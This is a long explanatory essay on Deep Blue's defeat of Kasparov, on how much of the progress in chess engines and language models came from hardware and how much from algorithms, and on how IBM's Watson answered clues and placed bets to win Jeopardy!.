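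Deep Blue's endgame tables don't fit any of the three rows, because a computer worked them out before play began. A program makes such a table by working backwards from finished positions until it has found the best move in every position with, say, four pieces on the board. Chess players used to assume that a king and rook defending against a king and queen had to stay close together. Thompson's table for this ending showed that the rook could often move away from the king and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against the table's defence within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Regan reports that Browne failed at first, studied, and captured the rook on move 50 of his second attempt. No expert had put that defence into the program, because no expert knew it. But the tables mattered little in the 1997 match.

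No one programmed Deep Blue's individual moves once it had left its opening book. Three weeks after the 1996 match, Horgan interviewed the team for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* in Scientific American. Campbell told him that it was hard to explain a move from a search of about 20 billion. Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, said that any cheap commercial program could "thrash" him, so he wasn't supplying the moves. But people had decided what Deep Blue should treat as a good position, and the machine never revised those criteria during a game. If it kept losing in the same way, the engineers had to fix it. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without grandmasters' advice or an opening book.

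### The matches with Kasparov

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. In the first game, Kasparov attacked its king fiercely, and Deep Blue spent two moves capturing a stray pawn. The experts were aghast, Charles Krauthammer wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), an essay for The Weekly Standard, but the machine had calculated that it could take the pawn and get back just in time to stop checkmate. Deep Blue won, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a game at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then changed his style and won the match 4–2.

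By the rematch in New York, Kasparov's rating had reached 2820, an all-time high according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. He won the first game. Near the end of that game, a bug made Deep Blue play a random legal move, which Kasparov reportedly took as a sign of deep foresight.

Kasparov steered the second game into a closed position, in which the pieces are locked behind their pawns and there is little to calculate. Computers had tended to play aimlessly in such positions, but Deep Blue improved its position little by little until Kasparov resigned. Grandmasters watching the game said they would have taken the winner for a great human player. Kasparov hinted that a person had intervened, but Krauthammer wrote that there was no evidence that one had.

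The final position of that game was in fact a draw. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's technical adviser, told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that they had discovered this with a computer in the early hours. Kasparov had assumed a machine playing so well must have calculated everything. Three draws followed, so the match was level before the last game, in which Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order. Deep Blue's opening book contained the refutation, and he resigned after about an hour.

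Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5. If Kasparov had played on and drawn the second game, and nothing else had changed, the match would have ended 3–3. So the result shows that a machine could now compete with the best player in the world, but not that Deep Blue was the better player. Kasparov asked for another match, but IBM refused and took the machine apart.

The match also gives reason to doubt that speed alone explains Deep Blue's win. A sequence of moves that people had prepared partly decided the last game. The second game was the kind in which extra calculation usually helps least, and the team had spent the previous year adding chess knowledge. Nobody replayed the match with the old evaluation function on the new machine, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

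### "Not an artificial intelligence project"

Deep Blue's builders were usually more modest about it than the newspapers were. C. J. Tan, who managed the team, told Horgan in 1996 that the chess project was "not AI". He said researchers call a problem AI until they understand it, at which point they can reduce it to a computation. Hoane added that attempts to imitate human judgement in chess had "failed miserably". On its website, IBM gave a short and a long answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, and both were "no". The page described Deep Blue as less intelligent than the stupidest person. McCarty (1997), in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, copied the page to a mailing list the day before the final game.

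The strongest denial came from Hoane after the rematch. Asked how much of the work went into artificial intelligence that emulated human thought, he replied that none did, that "it is not an artificial intelligence project in any way", and that "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation". The quotation goes back at least to Krauthammer's essay of 26 May 1997. Krauthammer doesn't identify the questioner or the occasion, but the answer closely matches what Hoane had told Horgan a year earlier, so there is little reason to doubt it.

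Critics can fairly cite Hoane on imitation, since Deep Blue did not reason about chess as people do and its builders didn't try to make it do so. His remark about sheer speed is less reliable because it leaves out the 8,000 parts of the evaluation function and the four grandmasters. IBM, which sold the kind of parallel computer Deep Blue ran on, also had a commercial reason to credit computing power. When Horgan asked how long the project would last, Tan replied that it was part of IBM's research into solving complex problems with parallel computers. Later in the interview, the company's public relations manager said the point of the chess work was to take parallel processing to other applications.

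Whether the project counted as AI depends on the definition of AI. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, disputed IBM's claim that it did not. He had a good case, because minimax and alpha-beta search were standard topics in AI courses, and researchers such as Newell and Simon had studied chess as part of their AI research. Drew McDermott of Yale made the more modest claim that the machine was a "little bit" intelligent in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*.

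Simon's forecast of a computer champion by 1967 was thirty years early. He told The New York Times, in remarks relayed by McCarty, that he had not understood that computers would match people through brute force. He still thought that Deep Blue combined brute force with selectivity much as people do, but in different proportions.

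## How much of the progress came from faster and larger computers?

Suppose, as a round figure, that computers have become a trillion times as fast since 1959. A machine a trillion times as fast as an IBM 704 would do about 4 × 10¹⁶ additions a second, more than any home computer can do and less than the largest supercomputers can. How much better would that make a chess program play?

If every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by b, a computer a trillion times faster can search d plies deeper in the same time, where bᵈ = 10¹². Then d = 12 / log₁₀ b, so the gain in depth depends on how the program searches.

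| How the program searches | Each ply multiplies the work by | Extra plies from a trillionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every legal move | 35 | about 8 |
| Alpha-beta search, which skips moves that can't affect the choice | 6 | about 15 |
| Alpha-beta search with modern pruning | 2 | about 40 |

Alpha-beta search already existed in 1959, so it counts as one of the old methods. Programmers who kept those methods and waited for faster and larger computers would have gained about 15 plies. With newer methods, the same hardware gives about 40.

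Regan credits two of those methods with much of the improvement in chess software. With late move reductions, a program ranks its moves by how they did in a shallower search, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. With null moves, it lets one side move twice in a row, and if that side is still losing, it drops the line. Both methods can go wrong. A program that searches unpromising moves to half depth may have to look twice as far ahead as an ordinary search to find a forced checkmate. The 40-ply search is therefore much less complete than the 15-ply search, but in practice it produces better play. Regan cites a 2014 contest in which a chess program on a phone "trounced" a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times as fast.

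Pruning also saves more work the deeper the search goes. If each ply doubles the work instead of multiplying it by six, a four-ply search takes 1/81 of the work, and a twelve-ply search takes about 1/530,000. Pruning is therefore far more valuable on a machine fast enough to search deeply. The value of better methods depends on computing power in a similar way for language models, which makes it hard to divide the credit for progress between methods and computers.

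### Berliner, Hsu and the next ply

Thompson measured how much searching deeper improved play by having Belle play against itself at different depths. Each extra ply was worth about 200 Elo points, but in a follow-up with Condon, the gains shrank beyond seven plies. Nobody knew whether going deeper would eventually produce a world champion.

In 1990, two groups from Carnegie Mellon published papers with opposite predictions about how far deeper search could take chess programs, and Murray Campbell was an author of both. After running long series of games between versions of their own programs, Berliner and his colleagues concluded that more depth without more chess knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Hsu's group forecast that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines followed past 30, would reach a rating of 3400.

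Deep Blue later searched to roughly the depth Hsu had in mind and beat Kasparov. Regan rates its play in that match at about 2850, give or take 190, based on the quality of its moves. That is about 550 points below Hsu's forecast, and Regan places the result between the two projections. Berliner's forecast is harder to judge because it assumed that programs would have no more chess knowledge than they did in 1990, and Deep Blue had much more.

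### Swapping the machines

IBM took Deep Blue apart, but people can still run old chess programs on new computers, and slow new programs down to the speed they would have on old computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine in a game. Hippke ran 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older programs, and matched the results to the speeds of real processors.

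Stockfish 8 played at a rating of 2850, Kasparov's level, when slowed to 68 million instructions a second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, could run about 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary personal computer could have played at the world champion's level three years before a machine with 480 custom chips did. Hippke estimated that modern chess methods give the same advantage as 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The advantage was smaller on still slower machines, because a very slow computer can't do much with any method.

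Some of the assumptions favour the new program. Hippke kept the memory constant, which may be unrealistic for a 1994 computer. The ratings come from games between programs, which, as Regan notes, don't connect to the human rating system. More seriously, the developers of modern chess programs set the weights in their evaluation functions by massive testing, so a copy of Stockfish on a 486 would benefit from calculations that nobody could have run in 1994. Hippke estimates the error in the speeds at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%, which is small compared with a gap of a hundredfold or more.

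The AI researcher Paul Christiano then asked for the opposite experiment, with an old program on a new machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested Rebel 6, from a line of programs that had won the 1992 world computer championship. Rebel and a current Stockfish played 1,000 games on the same modern computer with equal thinking time, and Stockfish won every one. If only speed and memory had improved since the 1990s, Rebel should have done about as well as Stockfish.

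Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, released in 2013, with Stockfish 13, released in 2021. They were close enough in strength to measure the gap, which can't be done when one program loses every game. Over those eight years, Stockfish's speed on a good processor costing under $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute (between 30 and 35) to play as well as Stockfish 13. Eight times the compute closed 189 Elo points of the gap between them. The whole gap was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because they match Stockfish against other versions of itself. Hippke concluded from these figures that compute explained 30–50% of the progress and better algorithms 50–70%.

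Another way to compare the gains is to count doublings. The new program's factor of 32 is five doublings and the new hardware's factor of eight is three, so the program accounts for about 62% of the total, which is within Hippke's range. The experiment covered only games of 30 seconds or less and only eight years of one program's history.

Hardware accounts for a larger share of the progress over longer periods. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that the very noisy evidence was consistent with hardware supplying about half of the gain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites an analysis by Tom Adamczewski in which hardware was roughly twice as important as software. Credible estimates of hardware's share of progress in chess therefore range from about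 a third to two-thirds.

### Outside chess

Chess may not be typical, so Grace also looked at Go, logic problems, factoring, physics simulation, industrial planning and machine learning. Overall, gains from better algorithms were about 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year for three decades, and faster hardware accounted for around half of that. The gains in physics simulation were also split about evenly between hardware and algorithms. In factoring, the largest number anyone had broken into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power increased ten-thousandfold. Grace couldn't tell how much of that progress was due to hardware.

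Grace warned that these figures probably overstated progress in algorithms. People write about the problems on which they have made progress, and the physics examples came from authors who may have been arguing for more simulation. Performance may also improve faster on problems that are easy to measure than on the vaguer abilities people care about. Later work supports this warning. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed the textbooks and research papers on algorithms and found that about half of the families of algorithms had improved little or not at all.

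Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared the effects of better software and better hardware on satisfiability problems. These are logic problems in which the task is to determine whether any choice of true and false for a set of statements satisfies a list of conditions. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which means that two decades of software improvements helped about as much as two decades of hardware improvements.

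Planning problems show a similar pattern, with some larger gains. In linear programming, a solver looks for the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints, such as how much of each product a factory should make. Mixed-integer problems also require some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline sends. Thorsten Koch and his colleagues, whose work Ho and colleagues describe, found that computers became about 20 times as fast on these problems between about 2001 and 2020. Better algorithms made solvers a further 9 times as fast on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. The solving time for 62% of a recent set of test problems fell from more than a day to an average of 104 seconds.

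The largest figure for algorithmic progress is for commercial mixed-integer solvers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports, from Robert Bixby's data, that these solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. They became several hundred thousand times faster, while hardware improved by a factor of about 1,500. Bixby ran a company that sold such a solver, so he had a reason to show large gains. But the tests stopped after 30,000 seconds, which made the early solvers look better than they were and so understated the gains. Even if the solver figure were a hundred times too high, algorithms would still have improved more than hardware.

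### Image recognition and language

A neural network acquires its ability in training, so researchers usually measure how much compute it takes to train one to a fixed standard. Hernandez and Brown, then both at OpenAI, used AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, as their standard. By 2019, training a network to recognise photographs as well as AlexNet took 1/44 as much compute. The best network needed 1/22 as many passes through the pictures and half as much arithmetic on each pass. Moore's law, the trend for chips to double their number of components about every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

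The factor of 44 is inexact because AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped then, the factor would have been 30. The improvement is clear either way, and it agrees with an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader. Karpathy kept the network's size and training data the same but used modern training techniques, which cut the error rate by about 60%.

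Better chips weren't the main reason that training runs grew, either. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest runs increased about 300,000-fold, far more than chips improved. Most of the rest came from companies spending more to buy more chips and run them for longer, so in this period larger computers contributed more than faster ones.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published image-recognition networks and used it to estimate what caused the improvement from one well-known network to another. Better algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the improvement and more compute for 30–55%. Most of the rest came from larger collections of images. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

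Ho and colleagues did the same for language models, using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. But the compute actually used grew about a millionfold over those years, and they attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling up and 5–40% to algorithms. They inferred the 22,000 figure by extending a trend and did not observe a gain that large in their data. They also couldn't separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text.

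### Methods that need large machines

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including estimates from other research for better text and other changes raised the total to about 76, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

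Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute. This finding accounts for most of the difference. They extended the trend to the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, to estimate the gains there.

| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
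| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

A fixed amount of compute can train a large network on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, influential advice favoured larger networks, but in 2022 researchers worked out that network size and the amount of text should grow together. This change of balance and the transformer account for 88% of the estimated gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold saving counts equally.

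For a network trained with 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the 2023 scale, the decade's algorithmic progress may have amounted to only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives over ten years. An IBM 704 running for a year would have done only about 10¹² additions, far too few to train a network even at that scale, so someone who had thought of the transformer in 1959 could not have found out that it was a good idea.

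The figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, pointed out that applying the results to the largest models meant extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. An earlier version of the paper estimated more than 20,000, at a somewhat larger scale. The experiments also did not directly measure improvements in the training text, and they left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its weights are adjusted based on its successes. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

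### The argument in 2026

If a method becomes more valuable as machines grow, it isn't obvious whether its gains belong to software or to hardware. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that builds larger mixture-of-experts models each year without changing the design. In these models, only part of the network works on each word, which saves about a factor of two in compute. The company's algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the older LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The 63% comes from using the same design at a larger scale.

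*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest to supporting the sceptic's view that progress came from larger computers. It compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, 80–90% of performance came from training compute. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over that period, while improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. By their calculation, the extra compute could account for the entire rise in the top score.

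By contrast, the compute that major developers needed for only a modest score on the test fell by a factor of 50, even though that score rose slightly. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small companies did. A single firm could also train two models whose efficiency differed by more than a factor of 40.

The 80–90% figure is evidence that size matters, but it covers too short a period to settle an argument about progress since 1959. By 2022, practically everyone was already using transformers, and the analysis counts whatever a transformer gains from more compute as an effect of compute. It can't show what would have happened if companies had spent the same money training LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues studied that question and concluded that the money would have bought far less. The two results are compatible, and Thompson is an author of both papers.

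In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling all progress not due to compute "algorithmic", because much of it comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models on different combinations of published language model designs and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. By 2025, researchers were starting with scrapes of the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

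The designs also mattered. Patel and Han think that the main contribution of model research was to make large training runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend too long moving data. A technique that prevents these problems may give no benefit in a small experiment but be essential in a large one. Careful selection of text may instead help small models more, because they have little capacity to waste, while large models can tolerate more low-quality text.

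Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of language models, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter and concluded that almost all existing estimates had been misleading, including his own. His best guess for the rate of software progress was ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, though he said the guess might vary from day to day. At ten times a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, and he couldn't see how designs that looked so similar would explain that. He thought that better data and scale-dependent methods both played an important part.

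According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Yet Ho also observed that models had improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods don't explain that improvement, and better data is a more likely reason. Reinforcement learning may be another, and Patel and Han credit it with many of the gains of the last two years. Developers publish so little about it that nobody has a reliable estimate of how quickly it is improving.

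Better data only partly supports the claim that progress came from faster and larger computers. A larger collection of text takes more memory, which a critic can fairly count as size. But choosing the useful pages is a method, and the choosing improved most in Patel and Han's comparison, since most of the collections they tested were selected from the same web archive.

### Why there is no single percentage

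The trouble begins with arithmetic. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a set of 100 problems gives these results.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10 solved | 30 solved |
| New program | 20 solved | 80 solved |

The new computer and new program together solve 70 more problems than the old ones. Replacing the computer first adds 20 problems and the new program then adds 50, so hardware gets 29% of the credit. Replacing the program first adds 10 and the new computer then adds 60, so hardware gets 86%. Neither order is more correct. Erdil and Besiroglu, and later Ho and colleagues, used a standard solution called the Shapley value, which averages the credit over the possible orders and here gives hardware 57%. The average is a reasonable convention, but it can't establish how much of the improvement each part caused, because most of the improvement appears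 only when the new program runs on the new computer.

How much of the progress is credited to hardware also depends on the standard of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on photographs halved about every eight months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved in less than a month. An old network can reach an easy standard with enough compute, so hardware seems to explain more of the progress. At a hard standard, the old network might need an impractical amount of compute, so nearly all the credit goes to the new method.

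Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed separating software that is simply better from software that is better adapted to big machines. To measure the first, one would run an old program on the hardware of its day and find how little compute a new program needs to beat it. To measure both together, one would run the new program on modern hardware and find how much compute the old one needs to catch up. The second method will usually show a larger improvement, because the old program wasn't designed for modern hardware. A newer design can also be poorly suited to small amounts of compute. When Karpathy gave a miniature transformer only as much compute as LeCun's 1989 network, it performed badly.

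Even for a chess program, holding hardware constant requires further choices. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke estimated that doubling the speed of a very slow machine adds about 300 Elo points, but that after ten doublings, another adds only about 30. Measured in rating points, hardware therefore looks far more important in the 1970s than in the 2010s, even if computers improved at the same rate in both decades.

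Large machines also help people find the methods. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at a small scale don't look good at a large one, and researchers without a large machine can't tell which ones will still work. A small program can also depend on the compute used to train a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. The apparent thirtyfold improvement in method leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

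Better methods have in turn increased the demand for hardware. Researchers developed networks that keep improving as they get larger, and without that improvement companies would have had little reason to multiply their training budgets.

### How much of the speed-and-size claim survives

Faster computers don't account for all of the progress. Old programs lose to modern ones when both run on modern computers, and in satisfiability, new software on old machines has done about as well as old software on new ones. These tests show that software improved, however the credit is divided between hardware and software, because the older program ran on equal or better hardware.

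Critics are right that faster and larger computers account for much of the progress. In chess, the evidence is consistent with faster machines accounting for half of it. More compute has probably been the largest single cause of improvement in the best language models since 2012, and between 2022 and early 2025 it contributed more than all other causes combined. Critics are also right that many celebrated methods would have been useless on the computers of 1959.

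The methods' dependence on large computers isn't evidence that they contributed nothing. The transformer needs a very large computer to reach its estimated 352-fold advantage, but an LSTM running on the same computer doesn't reach it. A critic could more defensibly say that since about 2020, most of the improvement in the best language models has come from building larger versions of an existing design and training them on more and better text, which was roughly true until reinforcement learning became important.

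## How did Watson win at Jeopardy!, and what became of its methods?

After Deep Blue, IBM looked for another public contest, one that would test a computer's ability to handle ordinary language. It chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, and in February 2011 its computer Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions.

A quiz clue can be about anything, so a program can't list every possible answer the way a chess program can list every legal move. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, examined 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues and found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, so writing a special program for each of those would not have been enough. Some clues are also puzzles. In a category called "Rhyme Time", the answer to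 "It's where Pele stores his ball" is "soccer locker".

Three contestants compete. After the host reads a clue, a light comes on, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. Ferrucci and colleagues explain that anyone who presses too early has to wait half a second before trying again. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try to answer. Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles, on which only the contestant who picked the clue may bet and answer. Everyone bets on the last clue, Final Jeopardy. Contestants therefore need to judge how likely they are to be right, usually within about three seconds. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound.

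### One clue from start to finish

One of the clues was "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia". The answer is Miguel de Cervantes, who wrote *Don Quixote*. Watson's question-answering software, DeepQA, dealt with such a clue in six steps:

1. Analyse the clue. Grammar programs work out that "he" stands for the answer, which should therefore be a man, and pick out the date, the place and the job.
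2. Search stored text. Several search engines look for related passages in encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. Watson had no internet connection during play.
3. List candidates. Document titles and names found in the passages become several hundred possible answers. The right one was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. If it was missing, the later steps could not recover it.
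4. Drop the weakest. Quick tests reduce the list to about 100.
5. Gather evidence. DeepQA searches again with each candidate's name added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rate what it finds.
6. Combine the scores. DeepQA merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and gives each candidate a confidence, an estimate of the probability that it is right.

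The two leading candidates for this clue were Cervantes and Henry David Thoreau, perhaps because Thoreau refused to pay a tax. A scorer that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Other scorers catch other mistakes. For a question about who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, DeepQA found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Counting matching words can't separate Ford from Nixon, so another scorer compares the grammar of the two sentences to identify who was pardoned.

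IBM's programmers ran DeepQA on old clues with known answers and used a learning procedure to set how much each scorer counted, rather than choosing the weights themselves. In this invented example with three scorers, each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Evidence | Learned weight | Cervantes | Thoreau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares words with the clue | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Is a man | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Was alive at the right time | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
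| Weighted total, minus 2.5 | | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Confidence | | 83% | 21% |

The last row comes from putting the total into 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the curve that Rumelhart and his colleagues used in their neural networks. If dates had seldom separated right answers from wrong ones in the old clues, training would have given dates a smaller weight. The real system had separate sets of weights for different kinds of clue, such as puzzles.

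| Part of Watson | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Facts | Text and databases that people had written, plus related web passages that a program had collected beforehand |
| Grammar analysis, puzzle handling and scorers | Mostly programmers, with some statistical components |
| The weight of each scorer, and the confidence | Learned from clues with known answers |
| The value of a game position when betting | Learned from millions of simulated games |

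Few of Watson's individual techniques were new. In *The Brains Behind Watson*, Boris Katz of MIT said that IBM had used several information retrieval techniques but executed them "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did". He thought Watson's most important ability was weighing thousands of candidate answers against one another.

### When to buzz and how much to bet

Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) that Watson normally buzzed when its confidence in an answer was at least about 50%. A correct answer wins the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so the expected gain from answering is positive when the chance of being right is above 50%. Their simulations suggested that contestants should use a slightly lower threshold of 42–44% early in the game, because staying silent gives opponents a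 chance to score. But Watson tended to be a little overconfident around 50%, so the higher threshold may have been prudent.

Late in the game, the best threshold could change a lot. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000, its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and one $800 clue remained before Final Jeopardy. A leader who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice the second-place score can't lose. A wrong answer would have left Watson with $27,200, still more than twice $13,500. If the second-placed player then got the clue right, Watson's lead would no longer be safe, but the same would have happened if Watson had stayed silent. Watson had nothing to lose by answering, so the best threshold was zero.

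For each bet it considered on a Daily Double, the program estimated Watson's chance of winning the game after a right answer and after a wrong one, and weighted the two by the chance of being right. The chances of winning came from a neural network trained on simulated games against statistical models of human contestants. The simulated games had no clues, only the probabilities that each player would buzz and be right. Gerald Tesauro had used the same approach for backgammon in the 1990s, and it descends from the way Samuel's checkers program corrected its own scores.

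In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 to each opponent's $4,200 and a 75% chance of getting the Daily Double right. Watson calculated that the best bet was about $9,300, but IBM had added limits on risk, so it bet $6,700. This lowered its estimated chance of winning only from 76.6% to 76.4%. On the last Daily Double of a game, human contestants bet $2,870 on average, much less than the $6,220 recommended on the basis of simulations. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that all their strategy work raised Watson's chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

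### From 13% to 85%

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which four people had been developing for six years. It was among the best in the world at answering the plainer questions in a US government-backed competition. The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and got poor results.

| | Share of clues answered | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
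| PIQUANT, its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winner of a televised game | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Jennings during his 74-game winning streak | 62% | 92% |

The human figures count only the clues on which the winner beat two opponents to the buzzer, so the winners knew more answers than the table shows. Ferrucci and colleagues measured DeepQA with no competition for the buzzer.

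DeepQA first ran on a single processor and took two hours to answer a clue. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut that to between three and five seconds. The machine that played on television had 90 servers with 2,880 cores, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

Watson needed that hardware to play the game, but the extra speed doesn't explain why its answers improved. DeepQA was already far more accurate than PIQUANT when it still took two hours to answer a clue, and the PIQUANT test had ignored speed. Computing power did help the team find out which ideas worked. Ferrucci and colleagues ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each, which together would have taken one processor more than 1,200 years.

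### The match and the buzzer

In the autumn of 2010, Watson played 55 practice games against people who had reached the semi-finals or finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. It won 39 of them, or 71%. In the televised match, which added up the scores from two games, Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. The practice record shows that the win was not just luck, though two games are a small sample and big bets can make the gap in scores misleading.

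The philosopher John Searle argued that Watson did not know it had won. Contestants complained about the buzzer. Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers became active and could press its button with a mechanical finger about eight thousandths of a second later. Human players had to react to a light, which takes tenths of a second. They could try to anticipate the light, but they risked a half-second penalty if they pressed too soon.

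Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two of the best players all wanted to answer, Watson would get in first about 70% of the time, compared with a third of the time for each of three equally fast players. They also estimated that the ten best players in the show's records tried to answer 85.5% of clues and were right on 91.5% of those, or 78% of all clues. The equivalent figure for DeepQA in 2010 was about 60%. It improved before the match, but Jennings and Rutter may still have known more of the answers, and a fairer buzzer could have changed the result.

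A fast buzzer helps only a player who is usually right, though. A player who buzzed first on every $1,000 clue would lose an average of $740 a clue with PIQUANT's 13% accuracy, but gain $700 with 85% accuracy. The buzzer advantage may have decided who won in 2011, but a few years earlier it would have increased the IBM system's losses.

### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

The Final Jeopardy category in the first game was "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

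Watson gave *Jeopardy!* categories little weight because they only weakly suggest the kind of answer wanted, explained David Ferrucci, who led the project (Rashid, 2011, *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*). If the clue itself had included "U.S. city", Watson would have given American cities more weight. IBM had tried using the category to limit the possible answers, but The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* explains that Watson got more answers right with that feature switched off. Many categories are jokes or puns, so taking them literally caused more errors than it prevented.

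The rest of the evidence wasn't strong enough to correct the mistake. Several American towns are named Toronto, and the Canadian city has a team in baseball's American League. The second half of the clue also left out the word "airport", which may have stopped Watson from connecting it with the first half. Eric Nyberg of Carnegie Mellon, who worked on Watson, said a person would have considered Toronto and discarded it because it isn't in the United States (Borenstein and Robertson, 2011, *Machines beat us at our own game*). Watson had no such final check. Its weights reflected what had worked across thousands of old clues, and it couldn't recognise that this category's title, unlike many others, was literal.

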